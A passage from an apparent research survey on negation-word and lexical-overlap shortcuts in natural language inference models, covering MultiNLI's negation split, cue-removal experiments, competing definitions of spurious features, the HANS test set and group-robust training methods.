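The negated ending lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average, but the ending without a negation lowered it by 17, so at most about 6 points come from the negation itself. Naik and colleagues also found no increase in entailment or neutral pairs that the models called contradiction, which is the error a negation shortcut would cause. All the models instead answered "neutral" too often. The added words are unrelated to the premise, so they reduce the share of words that the two sentences have in common, and the models had learned that low overlap means neutral.

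The test is also limited because its added ending, "and false is not true", contains *not*, which the four-word rule leaves out. Adding the ending therefore doesn't change a pair's group in the negation split, and the result is only weak evidence about reliance on *never* or *nothing*.

Naik and colleagues also retrained two of the models on data that included the negated ending. The plain BiLSTM recovered to 68.9% on the test with that ending but scored only 49.0% when the ending was "green is not red", because it had learned to ignore just one phrase. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) describes a version for large language models that picks one of six endings at random. Three of these use words from the four-word rule ("no square is a circle", "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change"), though the last isn't true by logic alone.

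### Removing the cue from real pairs

The most thorough test is *UNMASK*, in which Ravuru and Srivastava looked for cues without choosing them in advance. They then checked whether BERT and RoBERTa, each trained with ERM on MultiNLI's official training set, depend on those cues.

To find candidates, Ravuru and Srivastava showed the language model GPT-4o batches of training pairs without the labels and had it propose surface patterns, each as a line of Python code that returns true or false for a pair. It proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after they removed duplicates and faulty code. They then kept the patterns that were significantly associated with a label in one part of a 5,000-pair sample and again in a held-out part. From these, they chose the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

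One of the ten is "negation words in hypothesis", but its list is much wider than the four-word rule. Its 21 entries include *not* and contractions such as *don't*, but not *nobody*. The code matches lower-case words with spaces around them, so it also misses "No one" at the start of a sentence and "nothing" before a full stop. The list covers 31.6% of contradictions, about twice as many as the four words, but its link with the label is weaker. Its odds ratio (the odds of contradiction with the cue divided by the odds without it) is 2.86, compared with 7.4 for the four-word attribute, calculated from the group counts of the negation split.

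#### Over-prediction

Ravuru and Srivastava then screened each cue by testing whether it shifted the models' errors toward the label linked to it. For a cue linked to contradiction, they took the training pairs that contain the cue but have a different correct label, measured how often the model answered contradiction anyway, and compared this with the rate on pairs without the cue. All ten cues passed on both models, meaning that the models chose the cue's label significantly more often when the cue was present.

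A shortcut based on negation words implies this lean toward contradiction, which rarity alone does not. Wrong labels, or pairs that are close to being contradictions, could also produce it. Ravuru and Srivastava warn that the higher rate might have another cause, so they added an experiment with edited pairs.

#### Counterfactual edits

Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove the cue without changing the relation between the sentences. The pattern's code checked that the cue was gone. Qwen3-32B then labelled the new pair without knowing the intended label, and GPT-4o tried again if the label had changed. The researchers fed the original and edited pairs to the trained classifier and recorded how much its probability for the cue's label shifted. They counted a cue as confirmed if the average drop was more than 3 points and statistically significant.

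In one edited pair, the premise is that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The original hypothesis denies this, "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The pair is still a contradiction and none of the listed words remain, although *cannot* is a negation that the list omits.

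The table lists all ten cues. The drops in it must be BERT's, because Ravuru and Srivastava report effects below 3 points for RoBERTa on three cues whose drops in the table are between 6.7 and 10.1 points.

| Cue | Linked label | Odds ratio | Drop in the label's probability, in points | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by both sentences | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
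| More than half of the shorter sentence's words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | yes | yes |
| More than 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| *Never*, *none*, *nothing* or *nowhere* in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | yes | yes |
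| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | yes | no |
| *There*, *was*, *is* or *are* in the premise, *no* or *none* in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | yes | no |
| *And*, *but* or *however* in the premise, *never* or *always* in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | yes | no |
| *Always*, *all* or *every* in the premise, *never*, *none* or *no* in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | no | no |

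Nine cues were confirmed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in all three training runs of each model. The general negation cue is among the six, so RoBERTa does depend on negation words to some extent. It seems not to use three narrower combinations, and Ravuru and Srivastava call it "immune" to them. That word is too strong for tests on 47 to 78 pairs each, compared with 421 for the general negation cue. The clearest case is the cue with *no* or *none* in the hypothesis, where RoBERTa's average shift over 78 pairs was close to zero. The cue with the highest odds ratio was not confirmed for either model, but it was tested on only 27 pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a sample that small would usually miss an effect of the size they saw.

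The method does not always find an effect. On two sets of film reviews, it identified words strongly linked to a positive or negative verdict, but removing them with GPT-4o had no significant effect for any of the words it could test.

#### Weak points of the edits

An edit can change a sentence's meaning as well as remove the cue. A human reader checked 50 of the edited inference pairs and judged that five no longer clearly had the same label, for example because GPT-4o had softened *never* to *rarely*. That change would also make a competent reader less sure of a contradiction. If one edit in ten softened the meaning and each of those lowered the probability of contradiction by 50 points, the average would drop by 5 points even if the model used no shortcut. The audit covered all ten cues, so the rate for negation may differ, but changes in meaning could explain part of the 7.9-point drop.

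When a pair contained several cues, GPT-4o removed them together, including all four in the Nepal example, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each drop as an upper bound on what one cue contributes. But the drop can only be small when the contradiction is obvious without the negation word, so the effect could be larger on pairs where the rest of the sentence makes the contradiction less clear.

The most important limitation for the negation split is that the edited pairs for negation words were all contradictions. On these pairs, BERT became less sure of a correct answer when the negation word was removed. But the inference that low worst-group accuracy shows reliance on negation words concerns errors on entailment and neutral pairs. To test it, one would reword those pairs without the negation word and count how many wrong answers become right.

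### When reliance and worst-group accuracy part ways

If a low worst-group score measured reliance on the cues, reducing that reliance should raise the score. Ravuru and Srivastava measured both reliance and worst-group score for some of the training methods they tried on BERT. To measure the change in reliance, they repeated the edits after training and calculated how much the shifts had shrunk, averaged over the confirmed cues.

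| Method | Worst-group accuracy, BERT | Worst-group accuracy, RoBERTa | Reduction in cue effects, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.1% | 71.3% | – |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 37.9% | 70.9% | 62.3% |
| DFR with fine-tuning of the whole model | 68.6% | 74.0% | 61.9% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% | 77.0% | 51.7% |
| LEACE | 35.2% | 71.3% | not measured |

Product of experts trains the main model together with a small model that is given only the cues, so that the main model is less likely to learn them. LEACE removes the directions in the network's representation that encode the cues.

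The two versions of DFR reduced the cue effects by almost the same amount, yet their worst-group scores on BERT differ by more than 30 points. Retraining only the last layer cut the measured reliance by nearly two-thirds but also lowered the worst-group score by 24 points. The retrained layer had to balance nine cues on top of a frozen network, and apparently lost much of BERT's ability to recognize neutral pairs as a result. The reliance figure is an average that includes word overlap and length, so reliance on negation alone may have changed differently. Even so, a change in the worst-group score does not reliably indicate a change in reliance.

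### Whether the benchmark measures what researchers use it for

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, by Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, examines the same issue by evaluating the benchmarks themselves. It sets three conditions for a useful benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different training methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar degree of difficulty from spurious correlation should rank the methods similarly. MultiNLI easily met the first two. The standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across its groups was 10.8 points, compared with 12.7 for Waterbirds, and the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods was 10.9 points, twice that of Waterbirds.

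To test the last condition, they needed a measure of how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They compared an ERM model with one trained on reweighted data, in which each example counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}, M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}, M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}$$

Here $X^{\mathrm{WG}}$ and $Y^{\mathrm{WG}}$ are the test inputs and correct labels of the worst group, and $M_{\mathrm{RW}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ are the reweighted and ordinary models. If the ordinary model fails because it relies on the correlation, the reweighted model should give the correct labels a higher probability, and $K$ should be well above zero. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI, so reweighting made the correct labels of MultiNLI's worst group slightly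 less probable.

This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that upweighting did no better than ERM on MultiNLI, and it is evidence that something besides the correlation makes the worst group hard. It fits less well with group DRO's gain of more than 11 points. Bell and colleagues list group DRO as the best method on MultiNLI, with 75.6%, but report almost identical values of $K$ when they use it instead of reweighting. One possible reason is that $K$ depends on the probabilities themselves, while worst-group accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest one, so a model can get more pairs right and still be more confidently wrong about the rest.

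MultiNLI failed the last condition. For most benchmarks that met the other two, a larger difference in $K$ from another benchmark went with less agreement about which methods are best. MultiNLI showed no such pattern (a score of −0.04, compared with 0.41 for Waterbirds). This verdict is weaker than it looks, because $K$ depends on the model and most of the benchmarks that Bell and colleagues compared MultiNLI with consist of images. They used BERT for text and an image network for pictures, and they say in a footnote that values of $K$ can't be compared across the two. They leave out another text benchmark from a later analysis for that reason. They also say that their results are no criticism of MultiNLI itself, only "of its adoption for an unintended purpose".

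### Which models the inference fits

It is reasonable to conclude that negation words cause some of the errors that BERT trained with ERM makes on the minority groups. The model predicts contradiction too often when a negation word is present, does unusually well on contradictions that contain one, and becomes less confident when an edit removes the word. None of these studies measured how many of the errors negation words cause, but the negative value of $K$ and the uncertain labels both suggest that it is far from all of them. Relying on negation words also need not always be a fault, since they do affect the correct label, as *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues.

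The case for reliance on negation words is weaker for RoBERTa. The general negation cue has an effect, but the narrower cue built on *no* and *none* had almost none. RoBERTa's higher worst-group score under ERM could mean that it relies less on negation words or that it is better at the task. The BiLSTM models of 2018 did not lean toward contradiction when Naik and colleagues added a *not*, so the stress test supports a word-overlap shortcut for those models instead.

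Large language models that have never trained on the split can't have learned the shortcut from it, although they may have learned a similar one from other text. But the errors reported in *How Language Models Process Negation* come from giving a negation too little weight, so a low score on the minority groups could have the opposite cause from BERT's. To tell the causes apart, a researcher would also need the model's accuracy on contradictions with a negation word and how often it chose each wrong label.

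## Whether a negation word is spurious or legitimate evidence

In the silence pair, the hypothesis "There was a short period of time where no one spoke" follows from the premise "There was silence for a moment". If "no one" is changed to "someone", most readers would say that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. The negation is part of what the sentence means, so a model that ignored it would get one of the two versions wrong. But knowing only that a hypothesis contains *no* shouldn't be enough to tell its label.

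Sagawa and colleagues call the link between negation words and contradiction spurious because it holds for most training pairs but not all. Researchers who have tried to define "spurious" more precisely disagree about whether it applies to a word like *no*.

### A word that gives the label away by itself

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input tells you anything about the label. With three labels, every word $w$ would have to satisfy

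$$p(\text{entailment} \mid w) = p(\text{neutral} \mid w) = p(\text{contradiction} \mid w) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Any departure from this counts as a spurious correlation. They name *not* in inference data as an example.

Their argument starts from the idea that understanding a sentence means combining many pieces, each of which reveals little about the whole. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated remark, so she doesn't judge a film review by that word alone. A model that does has learned how often people use the word in a certain kind of text, which is different from understanding how words combine.

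They test the condition word by word. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences have a given label, the statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - \frac{1}{3}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\,/\,n}}$$

The negation attribute appears in 14,671 training pairs, 76.1% of them contradictions, which gives a $z$ of about 110. Gardner and colleagues' threshold, corrected for the 28,000 words they tested in SNLI, is about 5. The test is so sensitive in a large corpus that a feature as common as the negation attribute would fail it if only 35.3% of its occurrences were in contradictions. In SNLI, the two words with the highest $z$ for neutral are *for* and *to*.

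To explain such imbalances, Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source and discards some of them. If the writer keeps every contradiction with a given word and rejects entailed and neutral examples with that word with probability $r$, the word's remaining examples are contradictions with probability $1/(3-2r)$. (Their own formula, for two labels, is $1/(2-r)$.) A share of 76.1% corresponds to $r \approx 0.84$, as if workers had discarded about five in six of the entailed and neutral hypotheses that contained a negation word. Nobody wrote hypotheses this way, and Gardner and colleagues offer the process only as a model of the outcome. But it explains why more data from the same workers wouldn't help, since the share would stay at 76.1% and $z$ would grow.

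Gardner and colleagues accept that single words carry information in ordinary text too. People who call a film "amazing" usually did like it, and a system for sorting reviews should use the word. Their condition applies to data meant to test understanding, where a model should not be able to score well without combining words. Under this reading, *no* is spurious in MultiNLI because the word alone reveals too much about the label, even though it can be essential to the meaning of every sentence that contains it.

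### Whether changing the word should change the label

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show how hard it is to make each part of a sentence uninformative about its label. The sentences have a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza isn't great". Suppose reviewers use negation in 10% of positive sentences ("isn't disappointing") and 30% of negative ones. With equal numbers of both, 75% of the negated sentences are negative, so negation is informative. If reviewers negate 20% of both kinds, negation is uninformative, but 80% of the sentences with a favorable adjective are positive. Negation and the adjective are both uninformative only if reviewers negate exactly half of the sentences of each kind.

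Something similar happens in inference. Hossain and colleagues found negation in 22.63% of MultiNLI's sentences. Suppose a premise and a hypothesis describe the same event and their writers negate independently at that rate. A negated hypothesis then contradicts its premise about 77% of the time, because most premises are affirmative. If a third of all pairs are neutral regardless of wording, about 51% of all negated hypotheses are contradictions. Assuming independence is crude, but the estimate suggests that part of the 76.1% would remain even if workers had no habit of using negation to write contradictions.

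Eisenstein's alternative is causal. A label is *counterfactually invariant* to a feature if changing the feature, with everything else held fixed, never changes the label. The term comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which uses it to define what a model must do to pass tests in which researchers alter an input and check the effect on its output. For example, replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review shouldn't alter its sentiment. If "pizza" tends to appear with praise in the training data, the correlation is spurious in the sense that worries people most, because a model could learn it and misclassify reviews by people who prefer sushi.

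By this definition, a negation word is not spurious, as the edit to the silence pair shows. Eisenstein proves that invariance and uninformativeness do not imply each other. The word "pizza" can be informative about the label even if changing it never changes the label. In a perfectly balanced grammar, negation is uninformative, but adding it to a sentence still reverses the sentiment.

The answer is more mixed when judged by stability across settings. Researchers usually care about causes because a link without a causal basis is likely to break when the data change, but the link between negation and contradiction has a causal basis and breaks anyway. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. The arithmetic above suggests that some link would remain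 there, though the software-assembled pairs of Vania and colleagues suggest it would be much weaker.

Eisenstein points out that frequencies tend to vary from one kind of text to another, while basic facts about a language stay the same. By this reasoning, the MultiNLI workers' preference for *no* when they had to write a false sentence is not stable, even though *no* keeps its meaning.

Eisenstein treats the text as the cause of the label, as it is for a reader who judges a finished pair. He notes that a writer may instead start with a label in mind, and MultiNLI's workers did. The worker who wrote "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all" used negation because the third box called for a contradiction. But the text also affects the label in MultiNLI, since a checker who read the sentence without its negations would choose a different label.

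Eisenstein also observes that neither informativeness nor invariance singles out negation as suspect. In his grammar, the verb and the adjective have the same status under both criteria, although most people feel that only the adjective should be associated with sentiment. To treat negation as suspect, a researcher has to bring in knowledge about language, as Sagawa and colleagues did when they chose the attribute for their groups. Eisenstein suggests one possible principle, that a feature should directly inform only a few labels across many tasks, but doesn't develop it.

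### Necessary without being sufficient

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He separate two questions that the other definitions run together. They ask whether the label would change without the feature, and whether the feature would be enough to produce the label. For a feature $x$, a label $y$ and the rest of the input $c$, they define

$$\mathrm{PN} = p\big(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \mid X = x,\, c,\, Y = y\big)$$

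$$\mathrm{PS} = p\big(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \neq x,\, c,\, Y \neq y\big)$$

$Y(X = x)$ is the label an example would have if someone set the feature to $x$. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that inserting the feature produces the label, among examples that have neither. Averaging over contexts gives a single PN and a single PS for each feature. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$.

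Their example has the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction, and nobody could tell that if the word *not* were blanked out. So *not* is necessary here, but it is not sufficient for contradiction in general. It is a spurious feature that even a perfect reader has to use. A director's name in a film review is also spurious, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label, and a reader can ignore it.

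To measure necessity, they had a language model replace the feature with something else that fitted the sentence, then labeled the new examples themselves. On 20 randomly sampled examples, PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap, and 0 for an artificial cue, two exclamation marks that they had added mostly to neutral hypotheses. The standard error on the 0.8 is about 0.09, so the figure is rough, but the contrast with the exclamation marks is clear.

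Almost every word is spurious under this definition, since some context can always cancel a word's effect. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose treating spuriousness as a matter of degree. Necessity also depends on context. In one of their examples, a woman is happy in the premise, and in the hypothesis she "angrily remarked" that something will not work. The sentences would still conflict without the *not*.

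### How often the label depends on the negation

Hossain and colleagues measured this on a larger scale in 2020. They took 100 pairs containing a negation from each of three inference corpora (SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE, a collection from the Recognizing Textual Entailment competitions) and checked whether removing the negation would change each pair's label. If it would not, they called the negation unimportant.

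| | RTE | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a negation | 7.16% | 1.19% | 22.63% |
| Unimportant negations, all pairs | 76% | 48% | 52% |
| Unimportant, entailment | 77% | 38% | 78% |
| Unimportant, contradiction | – | 24% | 24% |
| Unimportant, neutral | – | 93% | 83% |

(RTE has only two labels here, and 75% of the negations in its non-entailment pairs were unimportant.)

For comparison, they ran the same negation detector on general English and found a negation in 8.69% of Wikipedia sentences, 28.45% of sentences in books and 29.92% in written conversations. Negation is therefore scarce in RTE and SNLI, but MultiNLI has about as much as ordinary English.

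In MultiNLI's contradictions, dropping the negation changed the label 76% of the time, which agrees well with the PN of 0.8 from Joshi and colleagues. It changed the label in only 22% of entailment pairs and 17% of neutral pairs. The silence pair, whose label depends on *no*, is thus unusual for its group. In most entailment and neutral pairs with a negation, a reader could overlook the negation and still be right, and a model goes wrong by giving it too much weight. The percentages for these two labels rest on perhaps 25 pairs each, and they include negations in the premise and words outside the four-word rule.

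Hossain and colleagues also produced evidence on whether a negation word is enough to determine the label. They added *not* to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both in 500 MultiNLI pairs, then labelled the new pairs. The premise "The lot upon which it is built had been vacant" entails the hypothesis "The lot had been vacant". Negating only one of the sentences gives a contradiction, and negating both restores the entailment.

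When only the hypothesis was negated, 47.6% of the pairs were contradictions, 24.0% entailments and 28.4% neutral. When both sentences were negated, contradictions fell to 14.4%. If a third of the original pairs were contradictions, adding *not* to the hypothesis could have turned at most about 71% of the others into contradictions, and probably fewer.

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 87.9% on the development set and 88.0% on the development examples that contain negation, but 66.7% on the new pairs. BERT scored 83.2%, 83.0% and 63.9% on the same three sets. So ordinary MultiNLI accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model can handle a negation that affects the label.

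The results are similar beyond the three corpora. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) examined eight more. One of these, QNLI, is an inference task in which a model decides whether a text answers a question. Negation occurs in 8.7% of its sentences, and 97.7% of the negations they checked were unimportant. RoBERTa's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92 on pairs with an unimportant negation and 0.67 on pairs with an important one.

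### How language models compute negation

Research from 2026 looks inside language models to see how they combine a negation with its context. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, propose that a model first checks whether two sentences describe the same event, and then whether both affirm it or both deny it. In simplified form,

$$r = m \cdot p_P \cdot p_H$$

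where $m$ is 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't, and $p_P$ and $p_H$ are $+1$ for an affirmative premise or hypothesis and $-1$ for a negated one. A result of $+1$ means entailment, $-1$ contradiction and 0 neutral.

Under the formula, a word can be necessary without being sufficient. When a negated hypothesis contradicts its premise, the events match and the premise is affirmative, so removing the negation always changes the label, and PN is 1. Adding a negation to affirmative hypotheses that don't contradict their premises turns the entailments into contradictions but leaves the neutral pairs neutral. If the two kinds are equally common, PS is 0.5.

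Doan and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, on short artificial sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA". When a prompt contained one relevant premise and two irrelevant ones, adding or removing a negation in the relevant premise shifted Qwen's preference between true and false 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one. They then replaced part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from a different prompt. When the events matched, swapping in the opposite polarity relation reversed the answer more than 99% of the time.

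The part of the state they had located using *did not* also worked for *never* and for *failed to*, which contains no negation word. These models apparently represent whether a sentence denies something, more than whether it contains a particular word. On 155 sets of MultiNLI pairs like the one about the vacant lot, the same interventions reversed the preference in 85% to 91% of cases. The models' own answers were less reliable, with Qwen labelling 80.2% of these pairs correctly and Phi 54.8%.

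The hypothesis doesn't extend to the silence pair. Doan and colleagues' formula treats "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA" as different events and returns neutral, although the sentences contradict each other. *No*, *nobody* and *nothing* usually negate a sentence this way, by ranging over people or things, so of the four words in the rule, only *never* is covered by their tests.

*How Language Models Process Negation* measures the gap between what language models compute and what they answer. On negated prompts, the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested preferred the correct one of two continuations 45% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the negation shifted their preference in the right direction more than 95% of the time. In two of the models, the researchers found that the middle layers represent the whole negated phrase, so that "not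 gas" promotes *solid* and *liquid*. To a lesser extent, these layers also suppress the negated concept. Switching off the interfering attention modules raised Llama-3.1's accuracy only from 50.5% to 67.8%.

### Correct answers in every group

A model can use negation words and still have high worst-group accuracy on the negation split. Sagawa and colleagues derive group DRO by requiring a low loss on every mixture of the six groups. In one mixture, all six groups are equally common, so the negation attribute is independent of the label and meets the condition of Gardner and colleagues. In another, every hypothesis with a negation word is an entailment. A model that does well on all mixtures can't rely on how often negation occurs with contradiction, but it can use negation words to work out what a sentence means.

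A careful human reader would satisfy this criterion and would also change her answer when "no one" became "someone".

Hossain and colleagues' figures for MultiNLI can be used to estimate how much accuracy a model would lose by ignoring negation. Among pairs with a negation word, a model that judged every pair as if the negation weren't there, and made no other mistakes, would be wrong on about 76% of contradictions, 22% of entailments and 17% of neutral pairs. At the group sizes of the negation split, its average accuracy would fall by only about 4.4 points, but its accuracy on contradictions with a negation word would be about 24%. That would be its worst group, and it is the one on which BERT now does best. The estimate is loose because Hossain and colleagues counted more kinds of negation than the four-word rule does.

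A model required to predict contradiction equally often with and without a negation word would also have to make errors. In the split's training set, contradiction is the correct label for 76.1% of pairs with a negation word and 30.0% of pairs without one.

Joshi and colleagues tried removing features from RoBERTa's internal representation by repeatedly finding and deleting the directions from which a simple classifier could read each feature. Deleting information about exclamation marks reduced accuracy on the inference task only slightly, while deleting lexical overlap caused a large drop. When they deleted negation, accuracy held up for longer and then fell suddenly. They explain the losses by saying that the model needs negation to represent larger patterns, such as "not good", so deleting negation deletes those patterns too.

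RoBERTa's representation still contained information about negation after group DRO. After ordinary training, a simple classifier could use the representation to predict with 86.7% accuracy whether a negation word was present, and after group DRO its accuracy was 89.8%. A second measure of how easily a feature can be read from the representation, based on how compactly a classifier can encode it, rose slightly for negation, from 2.6 to 2.8, but fell from 47.6 to 14.7 for the exclamation marks.

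Balancing the data doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups either. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a label-balanced set of pairs with high lexical overlap, and it did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments. The two kinds of pair require different knowledge. Entailments with a negation word may likewise depend on constructions that are rare in training, such as double negation, and a model needs more examples or a better grasp of the language to handle those. When Hossain and colleagues added 70% of their new MultiNLI pairs to the training data, RoBERTa's accuracy on the remaining 30% rose only from 64.0% to 67.3%.

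## The cues the negation attribute leaves out

A model could interpret all four negation words correctly and still treat the word *some* as a sign of entailment, *because* as a sign of neutral, or high word overlap between premise and hypothesis as proof of entailment. The negation split does not group pairs by these cues, so the same group accuracy includes both pairs where the cues suggest the right label and pairs where they suggest the wrong one.

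### What the six groups merge

The attribute does not distinguish between its four words. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, divided them into two sets and counted each in the split's training data. *Nobody* or *nothing* appears in 1,872 pairs, 75.1% of them contradictions, and *no* or *never* appears in 12,962, 76.4% of them contradictions. (Their total is 163 pairs above the split's own count, probably because they repeated the word search with slightly different rules.) The two sets predict contradiction about equally well, so merging them barely changes the correlation, but it can hide a failure. Only 215 of the 1,533 entailments with a listed word have *nobody* or *nothing*, so a model that got those 215 wrong and the rest right would still score 86% on the group.

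The attribute also concerns only one label, contradiction. The two minority groups hold the examples that break the rule that a negation word means contradiction. The examples that break the rule "*because* means neutral" are entailments and contradictions that contain *because*. The split spreads them over four groups, and they make up a small fraction of each.

Some cues depend on how the premise and hypothesis relate, rather than on the hypothesis alone. The best known is lexical overlap, in which the two sentences share words.

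### Lexical overlap and the HANS test set

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on inference data learn three heuristics, each of which predicts entailment from the form of the sentences alone. For each heuristic, the table gives an example where it fails and the numbers of MultiNLI training pairs that support and contradict it.

| Heuristic | What the model assumes | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
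|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made of the premise's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of the premise's words follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

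A grammatical unit of the premise is also a run of words from the premise, and any such run uses only the premise's words, so the counts in each row include those in the row below.

When a hypothesis uses only the premise's words, the label is entailment 89% of the time. By comparison, hypotheses with negation words are labeled contradiction 76.1% of the time. But pairs with complete overlap make up only about 0.6% of the training set. Partial overlap is much more common, and in the *UNMASK* experiments, removing it shifted BERT's predictions more than removing negation words did.

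Of the 261 exceptions to the overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could explain these with a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. Only 128 pairs would then count against the heuristic. The four-word rule can't detect this pattern because it ignores the premise.

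To test for the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 artificial pairs. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns that could plausibly perform or undergo every action, so that a model couldn't succeed by rejecting implausible sentences. For constructions that depend on a particular verb, they used only verbs that appear in the required constructions at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set.

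HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear in its sentences. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open the possibility that the actor also helped the judge, but suggests otherwise. McCoy and colleagues therefore counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MultiNLI: the Decomposable Attention Model, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which follows a parse of the sentence; and BERT. All four did well on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS they labelled nearly all the entailments correctly, but their accuracy on the non-entailments was below 10% in most cases, where guessing would give 50%. BERT was the best of the four on the overlap and constituent pairs, though still far below chance. It was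 right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It was never right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

These results are better evidence of a shortcut than a low worst-group score. A model that merely had difficulty with the sentences would give a mixture of answers, but these models answered "entailment" almost every time. Also, with two labels, a wrong answer can only be the other label.

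McCoy and colleagues think BERT failed largely because of MultiNLI, since other tests had shown that BERT can represent the grammatical relations it needed. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data reduced the problem. Architecture also mattered somewhat, because SPINN did markedly better than the Decomposable Attention Model and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data.

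Group accuracies on the negation split would barely reflect any of this. If pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic are as common in the split's 206,175 training pairs as in the official training set, there should be about 137 of them, mostly in the neutral and contradiction groups without a negation word. Each of those groups has more than 57,000 pairs, so a model that got all 137 wrong would lose at most a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy on either group.

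### Whether a gain on negation carries over

A method that makes a model less dependent on one shortcut might also make it less dependent on others. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *AGRO* by scoring models on both negation and overlap. They trained DeBERTa, a more recent model than BERT and RoBERTa, on the negation split and tested it on two groups of pairs, one where the negation shortcut fails and one where the overlap shortcut fails. In the second group, more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, but the label is not entailment.

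| Training method | All test pairs | Negation shortcut fails | Overlap shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.0% | 75.8% | 45.5% |
| Group DRO with the negation groups | 84.8% | 84.2% | 43.1% |
| JTT, tuned without group labels | 79.6% | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| AGRO | 85.3% | 82.3% | 51.8% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the negation group by 8.4 points and lowered it on the overlap group by 2.4. In the same experiment with RoBERTa, it raised accuracy on negation by 4.3 points and lowered it on overlap by 5.2. A researcher who looked only at the negation groups would conclude that group DRO had nearly closed the gap to average accuracy, although the model was wrong on more than half of the overlap group.

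The losses on overlap are less certain than the gains on negation. If exceptions occur in the split's test set at the rate McCoy and colleagues found, there are only about 80 of them. The 90% threshold is looser and should include more, but even with 200 pairs the standard error at 45% accuracy would be 3.5 points. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that robustness carries over from negation to overlap, and only weak evidence that it lowers accuracy on overlap.

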